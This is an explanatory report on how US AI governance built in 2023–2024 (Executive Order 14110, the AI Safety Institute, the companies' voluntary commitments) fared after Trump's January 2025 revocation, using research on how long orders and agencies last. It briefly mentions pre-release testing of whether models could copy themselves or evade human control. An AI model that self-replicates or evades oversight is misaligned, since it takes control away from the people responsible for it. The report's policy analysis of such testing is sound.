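# How well US AI governance built in 2023 and 2024 survived the 2025 policy reversal

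## The 2023 order, the AI Safety Institute and the January 2025 reversal

Between July 2023 and August 2024, the US federal government made its first arrangements to oversee the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. President Joe Biden's administration secured voluntary promises from leading developers, Biden signed an executive order, and the Commerce Department opened a small institute to test models for dangerous capabilities. Congress wrote none of this into law. On 20 January 2025, hours after returning to office, President Donald Trump revoked the order. The institute stayed open, later under new names and with a narrower job. By mid-2026, the Trump administration was expanding pre-release testing of models.

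Many people in AI policy conclude from this history that AI safety advocates could not keep their influence because they had won it quickly, while attention was high. Whether that is right depends on what the advocates built and which parts of it Trump's reversal undid.

### Why 2023 counted as a policy window

A policy window is a short period in which attention and political will make new policy possible. The political scientist John Kingdon set out the idea in 1984, drawing on an older picture of organisations as "garbage cans". Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that in this picture, problems, solutions and decision-makers move about separately and meet unpredictably. Kingdon sorted these elements into three streams: the problems people notice, the proposals specialists have ready, and the politics of the moment. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe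 a window as an often fleeting chance to join the three. According to the summary in Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a new problem, a new administration or a shift in the national mood can open a window. It closes when the crisis passes, when key people leave, when the problem seems fixed, or when nobody can agree on a single remedy.

2023 easily meets those tests. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and groups worried about the most advanced models saw a chance to influence policy and worked hard to use it, as Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* recounts. A timeline in The Republic of Agora (2024) shows how much happened the following spring. On 16 May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to Congress about the risks of rapid development. Two weeks later the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence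 statement, signed by the heads of top AI companies, that made preventing human extinction from AI a global priority. In June the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, announced a framework for AI legislation. Biden was privately worried too. His deputy chief of staff at the time said those worries grew after Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety*.

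The proposals were also ready. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, already had a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Congress was unusually willing to listen. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, an advocate who met dozens of staffers in May and June 2023 reports that they had no settled positions and seemed to want to learn. The advocate wondered how long this could last and thought polarisation might end it.

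### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

The Biden administration began with voluntary commitments from AI companies, which it could get faster than rules. On 21 July 2023 Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In that day's fact sheet, preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the administration also announced that an executive order was coming and that it would seek bipartisan legislation.

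The companies made eight commitments, which the White House printed in full in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The most demanding was to red-team their models before every major release. This meant attacking the models, with outside experts taking part, to find out whether the models could help with biological or chemical weapons, hack, or copy themselves. The companies also promised to share what they learned about these dangers with one another and with governments, and to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft. The other five commitments were to reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on each model's abilities and limits, research bias and privacy, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

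The commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so they covered no existing product when signed. The text provides for no penalties or inspectors. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Eight more companies joined in September, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a "bridge to government action".

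### The 2023 order

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. A president can use one to exercise powers that Congress has granted, but not to create new ones, and the next president can revoke it by signing another order.

The 2023 executive order assigned more than 100 specific actions to over 50 federal entities, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024). Its strongest provision relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. It directed the Commerce Secretary to require developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report their training plans, their protection of model weights and their red-teaming results. These were very large,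 general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping non-experts make weapons or by evading human control.

Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second also had to report it. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days. The companies had to disclose their test results, but they did not have to pass any test or obtain a licence.

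The rest of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers a much wider range of subjects. Biden gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming and told the Energy Department to build tools for evaluating nuclear, biological and chemical dangers. He also instructed agencies to ease visas for AI specialists, appoint chief AI officers, protect workers, and act against discrimination by AI in hiring, housing, policing and public benefits. In one paragraph he asked for AI tools to mitigate climate change, and one section is titled "Advancing Equity and Civil Rights".

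### The institute at NIST

Biden's order created new bodies, including a White House AI Council and an advisory board on AI safety at the Department of Homeland Security, but it did not create or mention the AI Safety Institute. The closest passage is a general principle that safe AI requires policies and institutions for testing systems before use.

Commerce set up the institute in the same week as the order, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was at an AI safety summit in Britain. The Department of Commerce (2023) announced that it was acting through NIST and "At the Direction of President Biden". The institute was to support the duties that the order gave to Commerce, but the order did not create it.

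Commerce Secretary Raimondo opened the AI Safety Institute, and revoking the order did not close it. A later Commerce Secretary could keep, rename or shut the institute whatever happened to the order. Press accounts have blurred this distinction. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) says the order "prompted the creation" of the institute. *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, by the legal scholar Frazier (2025), says the institute was "created in the wake of" the order. Both phrases are fair enough as chronology, but a reader could take them to mean that the order founded the institute.

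The AI Safety Institute was founded to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, to develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and to give researchers places to test for emerging risks. After a year, the Department of Commerce had a working institute and an associated consortium of about 280 members. The institute itself had only about 30 employees in Washington and San Francisco in January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025).

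The institute's most important agreements were the memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI that it announced on 29 August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release. Its staff would research ways to measure and reduce risks with the companies, and planned to suggest safety improvements together with their British counterparts. This began the US government's formal pre-deployment evaluation, which tests models for dangerous capabilities before they reach the public. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so either company could have withdrawn, but NIST's announcement did not make them conditional on the order staying in force.

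### Two orders in January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order through Executive Order 14148 of 20 January 2025. A later White House order, *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, cites that number and gives the total as 78 revoked orders and memoranda. In the Federal Register (2025), the AI order is item (ggg) on the list, between an order about COVID-19 vaccination of federal workers and one about sanctions over violence in the West Bank. In the opening section of Executive Order 14148, Trump attacks diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI. He also told two White House policy directors to review everything agencies had done under the listed orders, and to rescind, replace or amend it as they saw fit.

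Three days later, Trump issued a separate order on AI, Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025). It made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Section 5 required three White House advisers, including the new special adviser for AI and crypto, to immediately review all policies, regulations and other actions taken under the 2023 order and identify any that "are or may be" inconsistent with the new policy, or obstacles to it. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, and grant whatever exemptions they lawfully could in the meantime. The order also set a 60-day deadline for revising the budget office's two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and a 180-day deadline for producing an AI action plan.

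Trump's January orders revoked the 2023 order and required a review of the work done under it. The test was broad, because nearly any agency action "may be inconsistent" with the new policy, but actions that passed could stay in place. Neither January order mentions the AI Safety Institute.

The immediate effect of the revocation is debatable. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* judged that agencies had essentially finished the tasks in the 2023 order, so revoking it had little substantive effect. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, made a similar point to The Philadelphia Inquirer, saying that the reports existed and anyone could build on them. This is true of the reports, but less so of the reporting duty for the largest models, a continuing obligation that was in effect until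 that Monday. Little is publicly known about how the confidential exchanges under that duty worked, so it is hard to say what the government lost.

### Five layers of durability

"Did it survive?" is therefore too coarse a question. The order was dead and the institute was open, and the reports were on the shelf. Durability here means how far a policy lasts after its makers lose power, and it has five layers:

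1. Legal force: does the instrument still bind anyone? The duty to report on very large models lost its presidential mandate on 20 January 2025.
2. Function: does somebody still do the work, under whatever name or authority? The function to watch is pre-deployment evaluation, which the institute and the companies could continue by agreement.
3. Organisation: does the body still exist, with a home and a budget? The institute did on 21 January 2025, and it later outlived its own name.
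4. Staff: are the people who know how to do the work still there? With about 30 employees, some of them recruited from places such as Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the institute could lose much of its skill through a few resignations.
5. Political support: do the people in power, or close to it, want the thing to exist? The 2023 order had lost this among Republicans before the election, since their 2024 platform promised to repeal it.

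One layer can survive the loss of another. For example, an office can keep its name after its experts have left, and a programme that has lost its legal basis can continue because everyone involved finds it useful.

### The fragility claim and four rivals

This section examines the claim that influence built quickly proved fragile. Tech Policy Press made a similar argument while the 2023 order was still in force, saying that the opportunity had been too brief for such ambitious goals and that safety advocates had failed to protect their gains. The dates appear to support the claim, since the order came less than a year after ChatGPT's release and lasted under fifteen months. A causal link is also plausible, because people in a hurry have little time to win allies in the other party, draft a statute or build an organisation with its own supporters.

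For the claim to hold, speed itself must have done the damage. At least four other things might have.

One is the choice of an executive instrument. A president can cancel any predecessor's order with a signature, however long the drafting took. Trump's list of 20 January included orders from Biden's first day in office and one from his last week. (This proves less than it seems to, since an order signed on a president's first day was hardly built slowly.)

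Another possible explanation is that Trump would have thrown out Biden's AI policy whatever was in it, because the presidency had changed parties. Givens remarked that the 2023 order built on themes from Trump's own first term, which fits this explanation because it suggests that the objection was to Biden. But Trump at first spared another of Biden's AI orders, a week-old one on sites and power for data centres, and said that it sounded like something he would like. That counts against both this explanation and the one about instruments.

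A third explanation is that Biden put the testing of dangerous models into the same document as civil rights, labour protections, immigration and climate, which gave opponents of those causes a reason to oppose the whole order. The language of the January 2025 reversal gives this some support, since it included complaints about diversity programmes and "engineered social agendas". Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI company Scale, strongly agreed with parts of the order but complained that it "had a lot in it". But the investor Marc Andreessen, a Trump backer, had attacked government scrutiny of AI as onerous regulation that would hold the United States back while China pressed ahead, an objection that splitting up the order would not have answered.

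The last is the rise and fall of perceived threat. In 2023 ChatGPT was a novelty and Elon Musk was calling for a moratorium on advanced AI. By January 2025 Musk was a close adviser to Trump, and discussion had turned to dominance and data centres. If fear drives policy, policy should return when fear does, regardless of how the first version was built. Fortune (2025) suggested that July that safety groups would probably make a comeback only after something had gone wrong and the public pushed back.

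These explanations are hard to separate from speed and from one another. Haste may be why Biden used an executive order at all, since he could sign one without Congress. Haste may also explain the bundling, if one big order was the only opportunity that year and advocates for every cause wanted to be included. Perceived threat is different, because it could have caused both the hurry and the later neglect. In that case, speed and fragility would have gone together without either causing the other.

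## Which executive orders, agencies and reforms last

Most executive orders are not revoked, so Trump's revocation of the 2023 order can count as evidence that it was unusually fragile. Political scientists have counted how often later presidents and congresses revoke orders, close agencies and end programmes, and the AI case can be compared with those rates. Whether a policy survives depends heavily on the legal instrument a government chooses.

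### What it takes to undo each instrument

| Instrument | Who must act | Usual time | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | A day, once staff have drafted the new order | Almost nobody, unless Congress passes a law |
| Guidance memo | The agency that issued it | Days to months | Courts, if the agency gives poor reasons |
| Final rule | The agency, by making a new rule | Often more than a year | Courts |
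| Statute | Both chambers of Congress and the president | Months to years | Either chamber, 41 senators or a veto |
| Appropriation | Nobody: most money lapses unless Congress renews it | Up to a year | Supporters, if they can win a new vote |

A president who cancels an executive order faces some resistance. According to *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on how presidents alter earlier orders, Congress can respond to an unwelcome change by passing a law, cutting funds or holding hostile hearings. Challenging the change in court is harder, because the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how agencies must act, does not let courts review executive orders, and few people can show the personal harm required to sue. Changing an order also takes work inside the government. The political scientist Sharece Thrower, in *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, describes orders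 as the product of long negotiation between the White House and the agencies. But canceling an order takes far less of this work than rewriting one, which helps explain how Trump could cancel so many in a day.

A guidance memo tells officials how to apply existing law, and another memo can withdraw it, though courts sometimes block the withdrawal. Barack Obama's administration used guidance to shield from deportation people who had been brought to the country illegally as children, as Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* (2017) recounts. Trump's Department of Homeland Security withdrew the policy in 2017. The Supreme Court restored it in 2020 because the department had not properly explained its decision or considered how ending the policy would affect the hundreds of thousands of people who relied on it.

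Final rules are regulations that agencies issue under powers Congress has given them. The Heritage Foundation's *A Note on Administrative Agencies* explains that most agencies can write rules with the same force as statutes. To remove a final rule, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments, answer the serious ones, publish a new final rule and defend it in court. Congress can cancel a recent rule more quickly under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which requires only simple majorities and the president's signature within a limited period. Rules finished in an administration's last months are therefore easier to undo than earlier ones.

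Repealing a statute takes majorities in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber over a veto. In the Senate, opponents can usually require sixty votes, except on budget reconciliation bills.

Funding lapses unless Congress renews it. An authorisation is a law that permits a programme and its spending level, and an appropriation is the separate law that provides the money, usually for one year. Supporters therefore have to win the money again each year. *Agencies by Presidential Design* (Howell and Lewis, 2002) points out that inaction by Congress has the same effect as opposition, since an agency without funds eventually closes. It adds that the size of the budget gives small agencies some protection, because Congress cannot fight over every line.

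### Hazard rates

The hazard rate is the chance that something that has survived so far will end in a given year. Suppose a government opens 100 agencies and the hazard rate is 10% a year. Ten close in the first year, and nine of the remaining 90 close in the second, leaving 81. After n years the share still open is (1 − 0.10)^n, or about 35% after ten years.

Hazards often fall with age, which can happen simply because weak institutions close first. If 50 agencies have an annual hazard of 20% and another 50 have a hazard of 2%, the average starts at 11%. After ten years, about five weak agencies and 41 strong ones are left, and the average has dropped to about 4%, although no agency has become any safer. So the fact that old institutions rarely close does not by itself prove that time made them sturdier.

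### Executive orders

Estimates of the share of executive orders that presidents later revoke range from about 12% to 31%. James Pfiffner and Joshua Lee, in Good Authority, found that presidents had reversed 508 of the 4,244 orders issued from Truman's presidency to Obama's (about 12%). Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, counted roughly 1,600 revocations among about 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and early 2021 (about 25%). According to *Between Two Fires*, presidents revoked 31% of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013 and amended 21%.

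Part of the gap comes from a single 1986 document in which Ronald Reagan cancelled more than 360 orders, most of them long obsolete. Pfiffner and Lee's total cannot include these, because they count no more than 64 reversals for any president. Without Reagan's document, Lowande and Poznansky's share would be about 19%.

Most executive orders are routine administration that successors have no reason to change, so the 2023 order's fate would look unusual even against the 31% figure. None of these counts isolates major, disputed orders, which would be the right comparison for the AI order. Pfiffner and Lee observe that the few orders that really set policy keep changing, and they give government secrecy as an example. Jimmy Carter loosened Richard Nixon's rules, Reagan tightened them, Bill Clinton loosened them again, and George W. Bush and Obama each changed course after that.

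In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Thrower (2017) examined revocations of executive orders between 1937 and 2013, relating the risk of revocation to both the fixed features of each order and the changing politics around it. She found that orders written while the president and Congress were in conflict last longer, which she attributes to better quality and wider agreement. That finding suggests Biden's 2023 order had decent prospects, since Republicans controlled the House when he signed it.

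The finding is shaky. Lowande and Poznansky repeated the analysis after correcting errors in the data, including 65 orders matched to the wrong revoking president. The corrections changed the results little, but the main political effects could be positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero depending on which control variables they included. The effect of disagreement between the two presidents held up best. It is the least surprising result in the study, and it fits January 2025 without reference to speed.

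The one piece of evidence on speed itself comes from a book by the political scientist Andrew Rudalevige on how the White House drafts orders. It suggests that longer deliberation among agencies makes an order last longer, though Thrower calls the supporting evidence preliminary. Orders that agencies discuss for months may also differ from others in subject and importance, so even a firm correlation would not prove that rushing an order makes it less durable.

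These figures probably understate the risk of revocation that a disputed order faced by 2025, because presidents now revoke orders faster. Up to 2017, no president since Truman had reversed more than eight orders in his first 30 days. Half of the 42 orders that Biden signed in his first 100 days aimed to revoke Trump administration actions, according to Ballotpedia's *Summary of Trump's first term executive orders on the administrative state* (2024). Trump's list of 78 revocations followed. By 22 October 2026 he had signed 292 orders in his second term, according to States United's *Executive (Dis)Order*, leaving his successor many to revoke.

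### Agencies and programmes

Federal agencies are reputed to last forever partly because of a 1976 study by Herbert Kaufman that undercounted closures. Kaufman found that only 27 of 421 agencies had closed. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) points out that he looked at agencies that existed in 1923 and in 1973, so he missed every one that opened and closed in between.

Lewis used the government's official directory to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them, or 59%, had closed. (Lewis prints 62%, but *Bureaucratic Deaths* in The Wilson Quarterly gives the correct figure.) The agencies had existed for a combined 6,550 years, so on average just under 4% closed each year.

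Many agencies were still open when the data ended, and nobody could know how long they would last. Lewis dealt with this by using a Cox proportional hazards model. It compares each agency that closed with those that were still open at the same age, and estimates how much each circumstance multiplies the hazard. These were his main results:

- A president from a different party than the one in office when the agency opened raises the hazard by about 67%. If the hazard starts at 4%, this leaves about 50 of 100 agencies open after ten years instead of 66.
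- The hazard is about twice as high when one party holds both the presidency and Congress.
- Agencies created by statute are about half as likely to close as those created by executive action.
- A complete swing, from one party controlling everything to the other party controlling everything, raises the hazard by 236%. Lewis gets this figure by adding the separate effects. Multiplying them, which is how this kind of model combines effects, gives nearly five times the starting hazard.

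The AI Safety Institute had no statute, and in January 2025 an unfriendly president took office with his party in control of Congress. By these estimates, the changes in the presidency and Congress together multiply the hazard by about 3.3, from 4% to roughly 13% a year. At that rate, an agency still has a slightly better than even chance of lasting a four-year term. The institute's survival therefore needs no special explanation, although an office of 30 people may be too small for Lewis's data, which leave out anything the directory did not list.

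Lewis counted an agency as closed only if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and function all changed together. A change of name alone did not count, nor did a move whole into a larger body. By that test the institute survived, because it was renamed and narrowed but stayed inside NIST.

Howell and Lewis used similar data, on 425 agencies created between 1946 and 1995, to compare how long agencies lasted depending on how they were created. Agencies created by Congress through statute lasted 17.6 years on average, those created by a department head 12.1 years, and those created by executive order 8.8 years. The institute belongs to the second group, because Commerce Secretary Raimondo created it. The averages don't correct for agencies that were still open, so they are better for ranking the three methods than for predicting how long an agency will last.

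A statute would not necessarily have given the institute five more years. Congress passes statutes for agencies that already have wide support, and that support might have protected them whatever their legal basis. Howell and Lewis argue that presidents often act alone when they can get money from Congress but not a law. Agencies founded this way start with weaker backing.

They also describe a case in which acting fast and alone worked. In 1960 Republicans dismissed a proposal to send young volunteers abroad as a "juvenile experiment". John F. Kennedy created the Peace Corps by executive order anyway. By the time Congress moved to give it a basis in statute, the Peace Corps had 362 employees in Washington and 600 volunteers at work in eight countries. Because Kennedy had acted quickly, groups had already grown up around the program, and members who wanted to stop it would have had to fight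 them.

Programmes end less often than the offices that run them. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) tracked federal domestic programmes established between 1971 and 2003, separating those that ended from those that Congress restructured. It found that Congress is most likely to end, transform or cut a programme when the partisan make-up of Congress differs substantially from when the programme was passed. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, gave the paper's figures on a podcast by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. In each of its first ten years, a programme has a 4% to 5% chance of changing substantially or ending, and about a 1% chance of ending outright. About 15% of programmes end within twenty years.

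That is far from Lewis's 59%. The two datasets cover different things over different periods, but much of the gap is probably because governments close offices more readily than they give up the work. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it gave the remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board.

### Beneficiaries and investments

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik argues that the political fight continues after a law passes, because the winning majority will lose power and the defeated groups can regroup. On the Niskanen Center podcast, he said a reform is better protected when it builds a coalition of people with a stake in it and leads consumers or firms to make investments that are hard to reverse and pay off only if the policy continues. It also helps if the reform divides its opponents or weakens the institutions they rely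 on. Repeal then becomes politically risky, even for later politicians who still dislike the reform.

Patashnik's main example is the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law of 2010. Republicans fought it for a decade in Congress, the courts and the states. The law survived, and people valued its protection for those with existing illnesses. But Congress repealed two parts that economists had considered among the most important, the tax on expensive health plans and the board meant to control costs. Patashnik thinks the law's timing also hurt it, because some of its costs appeared at once while several of the main benefits took three or four years to arrive. Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, is a stronger case. Patashnik and Zelizer call it a tremendous political success, although it did not lead to coverage for other groups, as some of its sponsors had hoped it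 would.

In the fifteen months it was in force, the 2023 order could have benefited some groups: AI specialists who got visas more easily, new chief AI officers in the agencies, and researchers and contractors whom agencies paid to build tests. These groups were small and had little in common, and most could keep what they had gained without the order. Revoking it would not undo a finished contract, and a chief AI officer is useful to any administration that wants to buy AI.

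Hard-to-reverse investment was even less likely. Developers had to set up ways of reporting to the Commerce Department, but this cost very little compared with training a frontier model, and they lost nothing when the duty ended. They also invested in red-teaming, but they had already promised to do so in July 2023 and had their own reasons to want it. The order itself involved little spending, because a president cannot appropriate money.

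Lowande and Poznansky draw a related distinction between orders that move, sell or assign government property and people, and orders that mostly set up procedures. They found that presidents were less likely to revoke the first kind in the following term. Under their coding rules, a task force or advisory body usually counts as procedure, because it borrows existing staff and produces recommendations. The 2023 order created the White House AI Council and, as Alston & Bird's *Executive Order Tracker* notes, a task force at the health department. It also told agencies to write many guidelines and reports. A new president could easily stop nearly all of this.

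The order did nothing to divide or weaken its opponents. Patashnik warns that a policy is likely to run into trouble when its benefits are spread thinly over many people and its burdens fall heavily on a few. The reporting duty fits that description. Everyone gains a little if the government learns early about a dangerous model, but only a handful of companies have to file the reports, and the public cannot see a disaster that did not happen. Even after five years, the duty would probably still have had no grateful constituency unless the reports had led to something people could see.

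### One order on a new technology

These studies cannot settle whether haste led to the 2023 order's revocation. They measure how long policies lasted, and only Rudalevige's preliminary evidence covers how long they took to develop.

They also don't measure how dangerous people think a technology is. Lewis's model, for example, includes only factors such as party control, war and unemployment. If alarm about AI faded between 2023 and 2025 while the presidency changed hands, a model of this kind would attribute the whole effect to the change of party. The problem is worse for a technology that changes a lot between elections, since opinion about it can reverse twice within one presidential term.

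Revocation is a crude measure of what happened to a policy. Most of the orders that Reagan cancelled in 1986 had stopped doing anything years earlier, so revoking them changed nothing. In the AI case, agencies had finished most of their tasks by January 2025, but a dataset would record the revocation the same way if they had never started.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. The office had most of what the 2023 order lacked, including a statute, a professional staff, a record of hundreds of reports and a governing board split equally between the parties. It closed in 1995, even though it was a congressional body that no president could abolish.

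Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 on a promise to cut government. They closed the Office of Technology Assessment without repealing the 1972 Act that created it. The annual spending bill for Congress itself gave the office only enough money to shut down. Patashnik's account helps explain why so few people resisted. The office's only real client was Congress, which was now under Republican control. Its reports were useful to the committees that requested them and, in a general way, to the public, but no industry had invested on the assumption that the office would continue, and no large group of voters received anything from it.

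The Office of Technology Assessment's 23 years are also weaker evidence of durability than they seem, because Democrats controlled the House until 1995. The office survived six years of a Republican Senate in the 1980s, but it lost its funding in the first year of a Republican House, which was the first in forty years. The 1972 Act authorising the office remained law, although the office no longer had any staff.

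## What survived of the 2023 order, provision by provision

Trump cancelled the 2023 order in a day, but much of the work under it carried on. The reverse happened to the Office of Technology Assessment, whose work stopped while its statute remained. Agencies did most of their work under the order through separate measures, such as memos, funding conditions and published guidelines, and each of these stands until somebody withdraws it.

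The table shows what happened to nine of the order's main parts through December 2026. "Replaced" means the Trump administration issued a successor on the same subject.

| Part of the 2023 order | January 2025 | December 2026 | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs and computing clusters | One compulsory survey done, quarterly rule only proposed | Ended | The revocation |
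| Checks on foreign cloud customers | Rule only proposed | Never completed under the order | Biden's term ran out |
| Memo on agencies' use of AI | In force | Replaced in April 2025 | Two statutes, a 2020 Trump order and agency interest |
| Memo on buying AI | In force | Replaced in April 2025 | A statute and agency interest |
| National AI Research Resource pilot | Running | Continued | Support from researchers, agencies and companies |
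| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | A condition of federal research money | Stalled | A 2025 order that promised a new version |
| NIST's generative-AI guidance | Published | Already complete | Nothing left to revoke |
| Labour and civil-rights guidance | Largely issued | Ended as White House policy | The revocation, though older laws still apply |
| National security memorandum | In force | Replaced in June 2026 | A new president who still wanted military AI |

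### Duties on developers and cloud companies

The duty to report large training runs is the clearest loss. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Obama delegated that power to the Commerce Department in 2012, and Commerce passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security.

The Act concerns military supply, so the Bureau had to explain why it applied to AI models. In the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), it argued that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers were already using AI, so the government needed to know whether American companies were building models that the defence industry could rely on. The Bureau said the government also needed to know about models' dangerous capabilities, so that it could prepare that industry for enemies who might use such models to develop weapons.

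On 26 January 2024 the Bureau sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified as building or planning very large models. It did not propose a regular reporting system until 11 September. Each quarter, a company would have to notify the Bureau if it planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, or acquire a computing cluster above the size threshold, within the next six months. The Bureau would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. For seven quarters after stopping such work, a company would still have to confirm that it had nothing to report.

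This was a modest burden. The Bureau thought that between zero and 15 companies met the thresholds, and estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of one employee's time.

The quarterly reporting system never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed it as a proposal in mid-November, and Commerce had not finalised it when Trump took office. Biden had ordered reporting "on an ongoing basis", but Commerce had produced only one survey and a draft of the quarterly system.

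Finishing the rule might not have saved it. Commerce took more than ten months to propose it, so any final version would have been recent enough for the new Republican Congress to cancel under the Congressional Review Act. Commerce would have had to finish by about the summer of 2024 to avoid that risk. The government was too slow here, which counts against blaming haste for the whole collapse.

Trump left the legal authority for the survey in place. The Defense Production Act and the 2012 delegation do not depend on the 2023 order, so a later president could use them for another survey, provided Congress keeps renewing the Act.

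Biden also wanted cloud companies to know who was renting their machines. His order directed Commerce to propose two requirements (Federal Register, 2023). An American cloud provider would have to report any foreign customer who used its computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. It would also have to make its foreign resellers verify their customers' identities and keep records of names, payments and internet addresses.

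These rules also had an older basis. Obama had declared a national emergency over foreign hacking in 2015, and Trump extended the response to cloud services at the end of his first term. Commerce proposed the rules in January 2024 but did not finalize them under Biden. Revoking the 2023 order removed the instruction about AI training but did not affect Trump's own cloud order. The revocation changed no company's duties, because the rules had never taken effect.

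### How agencies use and buy AI

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which tells agencies how to carry out a president's policies, issued two AI memos in 2024, M-24-10 on using AI and M-24-18 on buying it. OMB replaced them with M-25-21 and M-25-22 on 3 April 2025, ten days after the deadline Trump had set.

The first replacement memo, M-25-21 (AGORA, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, 2025), opens quite differently from its predecessor, directing agencies to be "forward-leaning" and to remove bureaucratic requirements. But the governance processes it then sets out are largely those OMB had built the year before.

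In *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, OMB director Young (2024) gave every agency 60 days to name a chief AI officer. M-25-21 gave agencies 60 days to "retain or designate" one. Both memos require the officer in a large agency to hold a senior executive post or its equivalent, but M-25-21 lowered the minimum rank in small agencies by one grade on the federal pay scale. The officers still advise the agency's head, keep its list of AI uses and oversee its riskier systems, although their first task is now to promote adoption.

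Agencies outside the Defense Department and the intelligence community must still publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) reduced the work by letting agencies certify 20 common uses together, including drafting documents, transcribing meetings and sorting email, but it stated that "to fulfill statutory obligations, these use cases cannot be omitted entirely". It also barred agencies from withholding an entry from the public just to avoid embarrassment.

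The biggest change was to the rules for risky uses. M-24-10 had two categories, safety-impacting AI and rights-impacting AI, and required minimum safeguards for both. Mintz's *OMB Issues Guidance to Federal Agencies on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes this as the most significant part of the memo. M-25-21 has a single category, "high-impact" AI. According to ML Strategies, a Washington consultancy, it covers AI whose output is the basis for decisions about matters such as civil rights, housing, credit, jobs, health and safety.

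Agencies must test high-impact systems before deployment and assess their likely effects. On OMB's 2025 inventory form, they also report whether each system has had an independent review, whether they monitor it for harm to civil rights, and whether people can appeal its results. An agency that cannot adequately reduce a system's risks must stop using it. OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place.

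M-24-10 already let chief AI officers exempt individual systems from its safeguards, although Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* lists waivers for high-impact AI among the new memos' key differences. Under the 2025 guidance, an officer must find in writing that a safeguard would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons.

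OMB removed most of the language about equity. Young had told chief AI officers to promote "equity and inclusion" in how agencies governed AI and to look for uses that produced equitable outcomes. M-25-21 drops those duties but keeps the narrower aim of mitigating unlawful discrimination, which it ties to the AI in Government Act of 2020.

So much else stayed partly because it also had a basis in statute. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) based the duty to report on the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, Biden's order and M-24-10. A year later OMB cited the same Act but replaced Biden's order with Trump's December 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, and M-24-10 with M-25-21. The AI in Government Act also requires agencies to file compliance plans every two years until 2036, whoever is president. OMB cited a section of the 2022 Act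 when it announced that it would revise the guidance on AI contracts.

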